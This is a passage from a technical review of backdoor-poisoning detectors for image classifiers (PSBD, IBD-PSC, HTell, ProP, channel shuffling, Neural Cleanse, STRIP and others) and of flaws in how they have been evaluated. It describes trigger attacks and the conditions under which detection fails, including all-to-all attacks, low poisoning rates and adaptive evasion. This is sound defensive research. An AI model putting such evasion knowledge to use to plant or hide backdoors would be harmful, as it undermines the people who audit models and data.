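| TinyImageNet | 92.9% / 12.1% | 93.9% / 12.6% |

PSBD missed few poisoned images but discarded many clean ones. In a dataset of 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images, a false positive rate of 13.6% means discarding 6,120 clean images. Against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, PSBD caught 98.2% of the 500 poisoned images but also flagged 18.4% of the clean ones, or about 9,100. A stricter threshold could reduce the number of clean images discarded, since the average AUROC on TinyImageNet was 0.967.

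Some of the false alarms may come from real members of the target class. If dropout pushes clean images towards "airplane", a real airplane keeps its label and looks as stable as a frog image stamped with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, flagging every real airplane and no other clean images would produce a false positive rate of about 10%, close to the 10.4% that Li and colleagues report for BadNets. That could be a coincidence, and counting the false alarms by class would show whether it is.

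### Enlarging parameters instead of removing activations

IBD-PSC also relies on poisoned predictions being stable, but it uses no randomness. Batch normalisation standardises each channel, then multiplies it by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Hou and colleagues multiply the scale and shift by 1.5 in the last k batch normalisation layers. They raise k from 1 until the altered network misclassifies more than 60% of 100 clean images, then make five copies of the network with k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 altered layers.

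An image's score is the average probability of the original prediction across the five copies. A stamped frog with airplane probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93 scores 0.964, above the threshold of 0.9. A clean frog whose probabilities fall from 0.60 to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0 scores 0.21.

Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem, which assumes that a layer's normalised features follow a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. Under this assumption, enlarging the parameters can make the features arbitrarily large, and sufficiently large features always lead to the target class. Enlarging the parameters would then change the predicted class of clean images but not of poisoned ones.

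The second conclusion is too strong for the layer just before a linear head. If the biases are small, multiplying a representation by a constant multiplies every class score by about the same amount, so the predicted class stays the same. Hou and colleagues also found that scaling up a single layer could require an unreasonably large factor and gave unstable results. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. It reached an AUROC of 0.972 to 1.000 against seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

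These experiments also show that clean images from the target class can cause false alarms. For WaNet, IBD-PSC flagged 69.2% of clean images from the target class, compared with 8.2% of those from other classes. For Blend, it flagged 18.3% and 2.6%, respectively. For BadNets, it flagged only 0.2% and 1.9%, so enlarging the parameters does not always push clean images towards the target class.

Hou and colleagues designed IBD-PSC to screen inputs to a deployed model, but a defender can also train a network on suspect data and use the method to test each training image. In an experiment with three attacks on CIFAR-10, this detected every poisoned image with a false positive rate close to zero. Networks retrained on the remaining data had attack success rates below 0.5%.

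### Why a backdoor changes the head

HTell inspects a finished model without showing it any images from the training set. Its starting point is the score, or logit, that a linear head gives each class i:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Here h is the representation, wᵢ is the class's weight vector and bᵢ its bias. Suppose the trigger adds a vector δ to the representation of an ordinary image. For the attack to work, the target class t must beat every other class j by some margin Δ:

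(wₜ − wⱼ) · h + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) ≥ Δ

For a stamped frog, the first term is negative when j is the frog class, because the frog's features count against "airplane", so the other two terms must outweigh it. Yu and colleagues cite earlier findings that δ tends to be nearly perpendicular to clean features, which makes wₜ · δ small at first. Training can increase this product by lengthening wₜ or changing a few of its components, or it can raise the bias bₜ.

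Which of these happens depends on the attack and the network, so checking only the weights' size or the biases can miss a backdoor. Yu and colleagues look for the common consequence, that the target class takes up more of the representation space. Random vectors should then fall in that class's region unusually often.

A small invented head with four inputs shows the effect. The inputs represent airplane features, frog features, truck features and the trigger. The airplane score is the sum of the first and fourth inputs, the frog score is the second input and the truck score is the third. If the defender draws each input uniformly between 0 and 1, the head predicts airplane 75% of the time. Without the trigger's weight, it would predict airplane a third of the time.

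The argument explains why a backdoor can distort the head but doesn't prove that it must, because earlier layers could make δ large enough for the attack to work with little change to the head. When Yu and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade HTell, detection fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. Moving the probes back to the last feature block raised detection to 92.1% and 89.3%.

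### Choosing the random vectors

The random vectors need to resemble the head's usual input. In many networks, the function just before the head sets negative values to zero, so the representation contains no negative numbers. In others, normalisation leaves both positive and negative values.

Yu and colleagues pass 32 images of random noise through the network and record the range of the resulting representations to find out whether they can be negative. If the values are never negative, they draw each component of a probe uniformly between 0 and 1. If the values can have either sign, they use a normal distribution centred on zero. They set its standard deviation to at least a third of the largest absolute value observed, because about 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean. SqueezeNet, which has an unusual convolutional head, needs normal probes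 even though its representations are never negative.

The wrong distribution can hide the backdoor. In the invented head, normal probes centred on zero make "airplane" win only 37% of the time, because the trigger input is negative in half of them and then lowers the airplane score. Tests on real networks also showed a large effect:

| Network | Detected, uniform probes | Detected, normal probes | False alarms, uniform probes | False alarms, normal probes |
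|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| VGG-16 | 98.7% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| EfficientNet | 62.5% | 96.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| PreactResNet-18 | 57.1% | 98.1% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

HTell converts the logits into probabilities and usually scores each class by its average probability over all the probes. For PreactResNet-18, it instead uses the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives more weight to a class that a few probes activate strongly. For example, if one class has a probability of 0.25 on each of four probes, and another has 1 on one probe and 0 on the other three, both average 0.25, but their scores on the second measure are 0.5 and 1.

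If the highest class score exceeds a threshold, HTell flags the model and names that class as the target. Unlike the anomaly index used in channel shuffling, the threshold doesn't depend on the spread of the other classes' scores, but it does depend on the architecture and the number of classes. In one set of experiments, the threshold was 0.179 for a ten-class task, where an even split would give each class 0.1, and 0.081 for a 43-class task, where an even split would give 0.023.

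### HTell's results and what they required

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, covering 21 attacks, 14 architectures and four datasets. On the main part of the benchmark, which has 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, they report a true positive rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11%, or nine clean models wrongly flagged. Testing a model took 12.69 milliseconds on average.

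Most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. In a smaller test with patch triggers and three sizes of ResNet, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models at a 10% poisoning rate, 46 of 48 at 5% and 43 of 48 at 1%. It wrongly flagged one of 60 clean models.

HTell can test a model without any images, but setting it up requires many other models. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean models and 485 backdoored models to choose the probes, the class score and the threshold for each architecture. An auditor with a new architecture would have to repeat some of this work, which requires training data and a set of known attacks. The auditor could instead rank a collection of suspect models by their scores, without choosing a threshold. In collections of clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 models, this gave an average precision of 91% to 100%, where 100% means that every backdoored model ranked above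 every clean one.

Clean-label and all-to-all attacks may not produce one dominant class. For these attacks, Yu and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare a model's full list of class scores with the average list from clean models of the same kind. This variant can detect that a model is backdoored but can't identify the target class. It detected 86 of 88 models with clean-label backdoors and wrongly flagged three of 30 clean models. For all-to-all attacks, it detected 693 of 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged eight of 210 clean ones.

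The paper's rule for this variant flags a model when its cosine value is above a threshold. This makes sense only if the value is a distance, such as 1 minus the similarity, because a rule based on similarity would flag the models most like the clean ones.

### Adding noise to every layer

ProP, by Ren and Li, also tests which class a network favours when the input carries no useful information, but it adds normally distributed noise after every activation function. Ren and Li run many random inputs through the network and count how often it predicts each class. The noise has a variance of 10,000 (a standard deviation of 100), which overwhelms the input. The class frequencies are almost the same whatever images the defender uses.

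Backdoored networks chose the target class almost every time. Ren and Li summarise the frequencies with a "benign score":

β = (1 − p_max) × s_rest / s_all

Here p_max is the highest class frequency, s_all is the standard deviation of all the frequencies, and s_rest is the standard deviation of all but the highest. Frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give a score of 0.44. Frequencies of 97%, 2%, 1% and 0% give 0.0006, which indicates a backdoor.

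The second factor can make the score misleading. If one class wins 40% of the time and three others win 20% each, s_rest is zero, so the score is zero even though no class dominates. A perfectly even split gives 0/0, although Ren and Li say its score is 1. Using only the highest frequency would avoid both problems.

Clean networks had average scores of 0.305 on CIFAR-100, 0.576 on CIFAR-10 and 0.483 on traffic signs. Across five attacks, backdoored networks averaged at most 0.099. Ren and Li report that ProP detected every backdoor, using a threshold they chose empirically. This is much weaker evidence than HTell's larger benchmark, because they averaged over only ten networks per setting.

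The signal also depended on the size of the network. For traffic-sign networks backdoored with BadNets, the average score was 0.003 with nine convolutional layers, 0.015 with eight, 0.066 with seven and 0.253 with six. A defender with a small network would need clean networks of the same size to know whether a score of 0.253 is suspicious.

### Why poisoned images can look both stable and fragile

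PSBD and IBD-PSC both flag images whose predictions barely change when the network is perturbed. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) also reports that poisoned images are unusually stable, with most BadNets and Blend images keeping their predictions under perturbations generated to change them. STRIP, an older detector, relies on a trigger still working after the defender overlays other images on the poisoned one.

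But some defences rely on poisoned images being more sensitive to perturbation than clean ones. *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (Chen, Wu and Wang, 2022) rotates and geometrically distorts each training image, then measures the squared distance between its original and new representations. Poisoned images moved much further than clean ones. The method treats the 5% of images that move furthest as poisoned and the 20% that move least as clean, and leaves the rest undecided. In most cases, almost all the images in the first two groups were classified correctly.

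Much of the disagreement depends on whether the perturbation damages the trigger. Triggers vary much less than the objects in the images, so the network can overfit to a trigger's exact form. Stamped images of different objects lay together in representation space before rotation, but afterwards they lay near clean images of their original classes. Chen, Wu and Wang conclude that the rotated trigger had lost its dominance. A clean frog image still has recognisable frog features when rotated, so its representation moves less.

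*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) similarly recommends flipping or resizing images before classifying them, because this can change the trigger's location and appearance. *REFINE* (2025) reports that stronger transformations reduced attack success further but also damaged clean features.

Applying dropout or enlarging parameters leaves the image unchanged, so the trigger enters the network intact. It can remain effective because the network responds to it more strongly than to ordinary features. Multiplying pixel values can either preserve the trigger or hide it. SCALE-UP, a detector that multiplies pixel values, relies on predictions for poisoned images staying the same. But pixel values cannot exceed 255, so the background around a white patch may also turn white and hide the patch. Hou and colleagues developed IBD-PSC partly to avoid this problem, since parameters have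 no such limit.

The choice of measurement also matters. In this invented example, a positive score means "airplane" and a negative score means "frog". The network has a constant bias of +3, the frog features contribute −8, and the trigger contributes +20. Dropout reduces the frog and trigger contributions to a quarter of their original size. Rotation reduces the frog contribution to three quarters and removes the trigger's entirely.

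| Image | Unchanged | With dropout | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | −5 | +1 | −3 |
| Stamped frog | +15 | +6 | −3 |

Under dropout, the clean frog changes class and the stamped frog doesn't, so the stamped frog appears more stable if a detector compares predictions. It appears less stable if the detector measures distance, because its score moves by 9 and the clean frog's by 6. Under rotation, the stamped frog appears less stable on both measures, because it changes class and its score moves by 18, while the clean frog keeps its class and its score moves by 2.

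This may also help explain why Cai and colleagues disagree with Hong and colleagues about whether a trigger survives channel shuffling, since a strong response can shrink a lot and still determine the prediction.

Distance and prediction sometimes agree. When Hou and colleagues plotted representations before and after enlarging the parameters of a network backdoored with BadNets, the clean images appeared to move further too. But the plots use t-SNE, which compresses many dimensions into two and doesn't reliably preserve distances. Distances measured in the original space would be stronger evidence.

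A third kind of fragility concerns neurons instead of images. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies* (2021) describes a repair method that changes neurons to increase the network's errors on clean data as much as possible, then removes the most sensitive ones. In a backdoored network, such a change can activate the backdoor and make the network assign clean images to the target class. The sensitive neurons are therefore evidence of a backdoor that is easy to activate, which is compatible with triggered images keeping their predictions.

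### When poisoned images stop being stable

Most of the evidence for stability comes from all-to-one attacks, in which the trigger alone determines the label. In an all-to-all attack, the label also depends on the original class, so the network must recognise both the trigger and the object. For example, a perturbation that destroys the features of a frog can then change the prediction for a frog image with the trigger as easily as for a clean one.

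In CIFAR-10 experiments for their FLARE paper, Hou and colleagues perturbed either the images or the network's weights and measured how far confidence in the original prediction fell. Clean and poisoned images showed clearly different patterns under all-to-one BadNets, but similar patterns under all-to-all BadNets, untargeted BadNets and all-to-all WaNet. Under these three attacks, confidence on many poisoned images fell by almost 1, the largest possible drop, as it did on clean images.

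Two other observations suggest that these backdoors are harder to learn. In the first ten passes through the training data, the success rate of all-to-one attacks quickly approached 100%, while the rates for the other types remained below clean accuracy. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the predictions highlighted a small area around the trigger for all-to-one BadNets, but larger areas that included the object for the other attacks.

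Detectors that rely on stability then missed most of the poisoned samples. The table shows the share they caught on CIFAR-10, across eight all-to-one attacks and seven attacks of each other type. MSPC is a version of SCALE-UP that learns which pixels to amplify.

| Detector | All-to-one | All-to-all | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP | 26.28% to 100% | 4.34% to 33.08% | 6.04% to 16.46% |
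| MSPC | 55.12% to 100% | 11.34% to 15.41% | 8.07% to 16.23% |
| IBD-PSC | 99.98% to 100% | 7.56% to 35.00% | 3.02% to 8.98% |

In some cases, these detectors did no better than chance. For untargeted BadNets, IBD-PSC flagged 7.12% of poisoned images and 7.29% of clean ones. SCALE-UP did worse than chance, flagging 7.60% of poisoned images and 22.99% of clean ones. The backdoor itself worked, with an attack success rate of 92.50%.

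The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, which could have affected how well the other detectors were tuned. But five of the six people who developed IBD-PSC also co-wrote the FLARE paper, so they had little reason to make that detector look bad. Similar confidence patterns also point to a problem that a better threshold would not solve.

Sensitivity to rotation might still work as a signal where stability fails, because rotating a stamped image can disable the trigger even if the network also uses the object's features. Chen, Wu and Wang included all-to-all BadNets in their tests, and the attack succeeded only 2.05% of the time after they trained a new network using their division of the data. But it succeeded only 2.72% of the time against a comparison network that learned its features without labels, with no attempt to find the poison. Most of the protection could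 therefore have come from the training method.

An all-to-all attack leaves channel shuffling with no clean class for comparison. Trusted clean images would solve this only if clean and poisoned images still responded differently to the shuffle. The similar drops in confidence in the FLARE experiment make a different response less likely, but they don't rule it out, because representations can move by different distances while confidence falls by the same amount. A direct test would be to shuffle the channels of networks with all-to-all backdoors and compare how far the representations of clean and poisoned images shift within each class.

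## How detection has been tested against baselines

Cai and colleagues compared channel shuffling with two established detectors, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Shuffling requires the suspect training data but no clean images, whereas the other two need clean images but not the training data.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the size of the trigger. If a 25-pixel patch sends any image to "airplane", the smallest change that does so covers at most 25 pixels. Sending every image to a clean class should take a much larger change. The defender needs the trained network and some correctly labelled images, and works in three steps:

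1. Pick a class and search for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images from all other classes to it.
2. Repeat the search for every class.
3. Compare the sizes of the patches and flag a class whose patch is unusually small.

The third step uses the anomaly index, with the median absolute deviation multiplied by 1.4826, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains. Suppose the search finds a 25-pixel patch for airplane and patches of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 pixels for the other nine classes. The median is 87.5 pixels and the median absolute deviation is 12.5, or 18.5 after scaling. Airplane lies 62.5 pixels below the median, and dividing that by 18.5 gives an index of 3.4, above the usual cut-off of 2.

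The method assumes that most classes are clean and that the trigger is small. A trigger that covers the whole image, such as a warp, puts no useful limit on the size of the patch. *Pick your Poison* (2023) notes that even when the trigger is small, the search can get stuck and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. It can also find a patch that works almost perfectly for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, one such patch looked like a real airplane.

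### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks one input at a time while the network is in use. It blends the input with each of 100 randomly chosen clean images and runs all the blends through the network. Blending a clean frog image with a truck, a cat and a ship should produce varied predictions, but a frog stamped with a trigger should be classified as an airplane nearly every time, because the trigger survives the blending.

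Entropy measures how varied the predictions are. For N blends it is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

where pₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives class i for blend n. If the network splits its probability evenly between two classes for one blend and among four for another, the entropies are 1 and 2, and H is 1.5. If it gives airplane 99% and one other class 1% for both, H is only 0.08.

To set the threshold, the defender measures H for clean images, fits a normal distribution and picks the value that 1% of clean inputs should fall below. For one CIFAR-10 network, H for clean inputs had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which gave a threshold of 0.28. With this rule, Gao and colleagues missed none of the triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per test. On handwritten digits with a small square trigger, they missed 1.85%.

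STRIP does not compare classes, so it doesn't need most of them to be clean. When Gao and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 class its own trigger, the highest miss rate was 0.1%. But they consider STRIP ineffective against source-specific triggers unless the defender already has triggered examples.

### The main comparison

Cai and colleagues tested seven combinations of attack, dataset and network. For each, they trained 25 backdoored and 25 clean networks, 350 in total. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing backdoored networks from clean ones.

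| Attack | Dataset | Network | Shuffling | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 1.000 | 0.669 | 0.459 |
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.454 |
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | SENet-18 | 0.917 | 0.578 | 0.611 |
| BadNets | Traffic signs | ResNet-20 | 0.880 | 0.341 | 0.587 |
| BadNets | TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.000 | 0.612 | 0.543 |
| Clean-label | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
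| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.954 | 0.314 | 0.442 |

They also picked a threshold for each method and counted correct verdicts:

| Method | Clean networks passed | Backdoored networks flagged | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 165 of 175 | 165 of 175 | 330 of 350 (94%) |
| Neural Cleanse | 130 of 175 | 89 of 175 | 219 of 350 (63%) |
| STRIP | 114 of 175 | 84 of 175 | 198 of 350 (57%) |

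Shuffling beat the better baseline's AUROC by at least 0.29 in every combination. Sampling error is too small to explain this gap, because with 25 networks of each kind, the AUROC of a detector no better than chance has a standard error of about 0.08. On CIFAR-10, shuffling still had an AUROC of 1.000 when Cai and colleagues moved the BadNets patch to another corner, placed it at random or gave it colour. Its results were weaker when several classes were targets.

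### Computing cost

Shuffling needs only forward passes, while Neural Cleanse runs an optimisation for every class. Cai and colleagues estimated the number of arithmetic operations needed to test one network:

| Dataset and network | Shuffling | STRIP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 6.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.05 × 10¹² | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ |
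| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-20 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.05 × 10¹² | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse needed about 750,000 times as many operations as shuffling, and STRIP about 16 times as many. The estimate for Neural Cleanse is the same for traffic signs, even though the method repeats its search for each class and there are 43 classes of sign, compared with 10 classes in CIFAR-10. The true gap on traffic signs may therefore be larger than the table shows. Yu and colleagues cite an inspection time of more than eight days for Neural Cleanse on a network with 250 classes.

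The advantage over STRIP is less certain. Repeating the shuffling measurement 16 times, to guard against an unlucky shuffle, takes as much computation as STRIP in these estimates. STRIP can also use less computation than it does by default, since Gao and colleagues found that ten blends per input, a tenth of the usual number, were enough on traffic signs.

None of these figures include training the suspect network, which a defender who has only a dataset would also have to do.

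### A threshold chosen on the test networks

Cai and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise its accuracy on the same networks they were scoring. A real defender can't do this, because it requires knowing which networks have backdoors. This doesn't affect the AUROCs, but it makes the counts of correct verdicts somewhat too high for all three methods.

Each method seems to have had one threshold for all seven combinations, because STRIP got exactly 25 of the 50 SENet-18 networks right. Given its AUROC of 0.611 there, a threshold tuned to those 50 networks alone would have got at least 26. If a detector gave all 350 networks random scores, the best threshold for those scores would get about 186 right on average, 11 more than guessing. It would reach STRIP's total of 198 about one time in 20.

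The choice of threshold inflates a useless detector's score by about three percentage points, while shuffling scores 32 points higher than Neural Cleanse. A single threshold that works for 10, 43 and 200 classes would also favour shuffling. That threshold has not been tested on a new dataset.

Even if the 94% accuracy holds, someone who screens many networks would get mostly false alarms if backdoors were rare. Shuffling wrongly flagged 10 of 175 clean networks, or 5.7%. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in seven flagged networks would have one.

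### Baselines at or below chance

Several baseline scores are below 0.5, which means that those baselines tended to rate clean networks as more suspicious than backdoored ones. STRIP's three low scores are within one standard error of 0.5 and could easily be chance. Neural Cleanse's scores of 0.341 on traffic signs and 0.314 against WaNet are each about two standard errors below 0.5, and might reflect chance, a poor configuration or a real reversal of the signal. In any of these cases, shuffling's 0.64 lead over Neural Cleanse is a poor measure of how well it detects WaNet, and its score of 0.954 is more informative by itself.

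Despite its low scores, Neural Cleanse detected most BadNets backdoors in ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. It flagged 20 of 25 backdoored networks, but also 11 of 25 clean ones. The detections are consistent with a later result from *SoK*, which tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors and found that they generally caught successful BadNets attacks. Those tests included only poisoned networks, so they could not measure how often the detectors flag clean ones.

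STRIP's scores need more caution, because Gao and colleagues built it to judge individual inputs. To judge a whole network with it, someone has to choose which images to test and how to combine their entropies. If all the images are clean, STRIP has no trigger to detect, so its score should be near 0.5.

If the images come from the poisoned training set, the result depends on how their entropies are combined. If 10% of the images carry a trigger and have an entropy near zero, the average would fall from 0.97 to 0.87. That is less than the gap between two of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, whose clean inputs averaged 0.97 and 1.11. Counting the images below the threshold would work much better, since their share would rise from 1% to about 11%. The comparison therefore provides some evidence about STRIP as a makeshift model detector, but very little about how well it does its intended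 job.

### One target class and heavy poisoning

Every attack targeted class 0, which is airplane in CIFAR-10. *Pick your Poison* found that Neural Cleanse can reconstruct an airplane-like patch for this class even when the network has no backdoor. If such patches are also small, clean networks would look backdoored to Neural Cleanse, and this choice of target would have hurt its results.

Shuffling was tested with only one target class, airplane, so it is unknown whether it works as well for the other nine. A target class may be harder to detect if its natural spread is close to the median than if it is already near either end of the range. But a naturally unusual airplane class cannot by itself explain the high AUROCs, because the clean networks have the same class.

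The poisoning rate was 10% throughout. *SoK* reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates. Heavy poisoning strengthens the backdoor, which may help every detector. It also helps shuffling by mixing more poisoned examples into the target class. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, about half of that class is poisoned, which should widen its spread most. Neural Cleanse doesn't use the training data, so this mixture doesn't help it.

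Heavy poisoning also lets a defender find the target class by counting labels, if the attacker draws the poisoned images evenly from all classes. The imbalance is even larger on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 500 images, so the target class grows to 10,450 images while each of the others shrinks to 450. Counting labels would give a perfect AUROC in five of the seven combinations, namely the three with BadNets on CIFAR-10, the one on TinyImageNet and the one with WaNet. It would take very little computation and need no neural network.

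This means most of the main table isn't evidence that shuffling is needed, though it doesn't make shuffling's results wrong. The clean-label combination is better evidence, because that attack leaves the class sizes unchanged and shuffling still scored 0.997. But in that test the attacker altered every image in the class.

### The missing clustering methods

The main table omits activation clustering and spectral signatures, the closest competitors to shuffling. Like shuffling, they require a trained network and its suspect training data, but no clean images. Cai and colleagues set such methods apart because defenders normally use them to filter the data and then retrain. But a defender can run either one on an existing network without filtering the data or retraining, for example by scoring each class on how clearly its internal representations split into two groups.

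Leaving them out makes it unclear how much the shuffling itself contributes, though it does not weaken the evidence that the shuffling method detects these backdoors. The simplest control would skip the shuffle but keep the rest of the procedure, measuring the spread of ordinary distances from each class's mean representation. If that spread already identified the target class, the shuffled copies would add little.

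### A test on largely inactive backdoors

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, reran shuffling with Cai and colleagues' released code. They tested networks whose training data contained poison but whose backdoor was still largely inactive. The experiment covered four datasets and nine ways of dividing the training data, with 25 poisoned and 25 clean networks in each of the 36 settings.

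Shuffling's AUROC averaged 0.469 and ranged from 0.227 to 0.616. The table gives the average for each dataset. The other columns describe the undivided setting, where the attack used the fewest poisoned images. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success when tested | Attack success once active | Average AUROC of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
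| Handwritten digits | 50 | 4.84% | 93.92% | 0.438 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 1.90% | 88.95% | 0.499 |
| Traffic signs | 300 | 5.09% | 78.03% | 0.531 |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 0.45% | 77.66% | 0.408 |

Neural Cleanse did no better. Its anomaly index for the target class averaged 1.062, about half the usual cut-off.

This is a limited counterexample to Cai and colleagues. If a trigger works only 0.45% of the time, the network has barely learned it, so there may be no dominant channel for a shuffle to disturb. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detectors need a fairly high attack success rate, and they expect both methods to work once the backdoor is active, but they don't report testing this. Some of their networks were also very small. The digit classifier, LeNet-5, has only two convolutional layers, so shuffling both disturbs far more of the network than shuffling the last four layers of a ResNet.

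The result matters more for auditing data than for auditing a model. Shuffling did not detect the poison in the training set, so a network that passes the test can still come from a poisoned dataset.

Some of the scores are also too low to be explained by chance. In the four CIFAR-10 settings where the training data was split into successive slices, the AUROCs were 0.256, 0.373, 0.360 and 0.227, so the clean networks usually looked more suspicious than the backdoored ones. Zhang and colleagues trained each clean network on a random 90% of the clean data. If the clean and backdoored networks also differed in other details of training, the anomaly index may have reflected those differences instead of the poison.

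The active backdoors in the same table would be a much harder test for shuffling than the original one. On CIFAR-10, 300 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate of 77.66%, whereas Cai and colleagues used 5,000. With 300, the poisoned share of the target class would be 5.7%, and a given gap between poisoned and clean shifts would add only about a fifth as much variance as in the original test. For handwritten digits, 50 poisoned images among 60,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 93.92%.

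Gao and colleagues also report a 99.86% attack success rate from poisoning 600 of 50,000 digit images. But they say 44,000 clean images remained, which would fit 6,000 poisoned images better than 600. Low poisoning rates are worth testing either way, because about 75 poisoned images were enough for BadNets on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*.

### Clustering methods on clean-label poison

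In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) ran activation clustering, SPECTRE and FLARE against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10. Each attack poisoned 500 images, or 10% of the target class and 1% of the training set. Han and colleagues then trained a new network on the data each method kept.

The paper's own method, SAGE, starts from a few images that an expert has checked, by default 20 clean and two poisoned. It removes any training image that resembles the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. Each table cell gives the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy of the new network.

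| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% / 95% | 4% / 90% | 12% / 90% | 5% / 54% | 13% / 93% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% / 95% | 89% / 95% | 90% / 94% | 7% / 55% | 27% / 95% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% / 95% | 94% / 94% | 56% / 94% | 10% / 46% | 46% / 95% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% / 95% | 94% / 94% | 76% / 94% | 7% / 49% | 34% / 94% |

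Activation clustering worked well against Narcissus but had almost no effect on the other three attacks, so a test with only one clean-label attack could have made it look either excellent or useless. Cai and colleagues tested shuffling against only one clean-label attack, so their result may not hold for others.

FLARE had the lowest attack success rate in the table for three of the four attacks, but networks trained on the data it kept classified only about half of the clean images correctly. Han and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data it discarded. FLARE always splits the dataset in two and removes one part. If the 500 poisoned images don't form a separate group, the split may divide the ordinary classes, and a network trained without half of the classes can't be much more than 50% accurate. Hou and colleagues had reported almost no false positives for FLARE on CIFAR-10,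 so its behaviour can change greatly with the attack and the poisoning rate.

SAGE kept clean accuracy high, but the model still assigned 13% to 46% of triggered images to the target class. Unlike the other methods, SAGE also started with two known poisoned images. Such images are hard to find, and Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct.

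The accuracy of the retrained network doesn't always show how much data a method removed. Han and colleagues also tested attacks that have no trigger and aim to get one particular test image misclassified. Against one of them, SAGE and a method called EPIC both cut the attack success rate to 5%, with a final accuracy of 90% for SAGE and 88% for EPIC. SAGE had removed about 900 of the 50,000 training images, including 480 of the 500 poisoned ones. EPIC had removed about 20,000 images, including only 60 poisoned ones, while deleting 20,000 at random would have removed about 200 poisoned ones.

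The two methods would have ranked equally on success rate alone, but their usefulness would differ greatly for a defender who wants to know which images are poisoned or who has little data to spare. Success rates would also omit a limitation of shuffling, which identifies a class but leaves the defender to decide what to do with it. Deleting the whole class would stop the attack but also remove every clean image in it.

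### What a fair test would contain

Recent comparisons have not settled how shuffling ranks. *SoK* reran 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments, and Yang and colleagues tested five existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on thirteen attacks. Neither study included shuffling, nor did the one by Han and colleagues. The only independent rerun of shuffling described here, by Zhang and colleagues, used backdoors that barely worked.

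In a better test, the clean and backdoored networks would have the same design, amount of data and training schedule, and would differ only in the poison. Each class would be the target in turn. Poisoning rates would run from 10% down to the lowest at which the attack still works, and the results would include both the number of poisoned images and their share of the target class. For clean-label attacks, that share matters more than the overall poisoning rate. An entire class is 10% of CIFAR-10 but only 1% of CIFAR-100, so no attacker could match Cai and colleagues' clean-label rate on CIFAR-100.

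The baselines should include label counting, activation clustering, SCAn and the shuffling method with the shuffle removed. They should also include newer methods such as HTell and PSBD, each tested on the task it was designed for. *SoK* recommends tuning every method with the same effort, because developers often tune their own method and run the others with default settings. If a method uses trusted images, it should also be tested with some poisoned images among them. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned.

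The thresholds should be set on separate networks, ideally with other attacks. A detection should count only if the method identifies the right class, as Yang and colleagues required. The results should include false alarms on clean networks, the number of clean images discarded, the accuracy after any retraining and the running time. Only about 5% of the papers in *SoK* report running time. Each network should also be tested with several shuffles. When *SoK* repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate after defence varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

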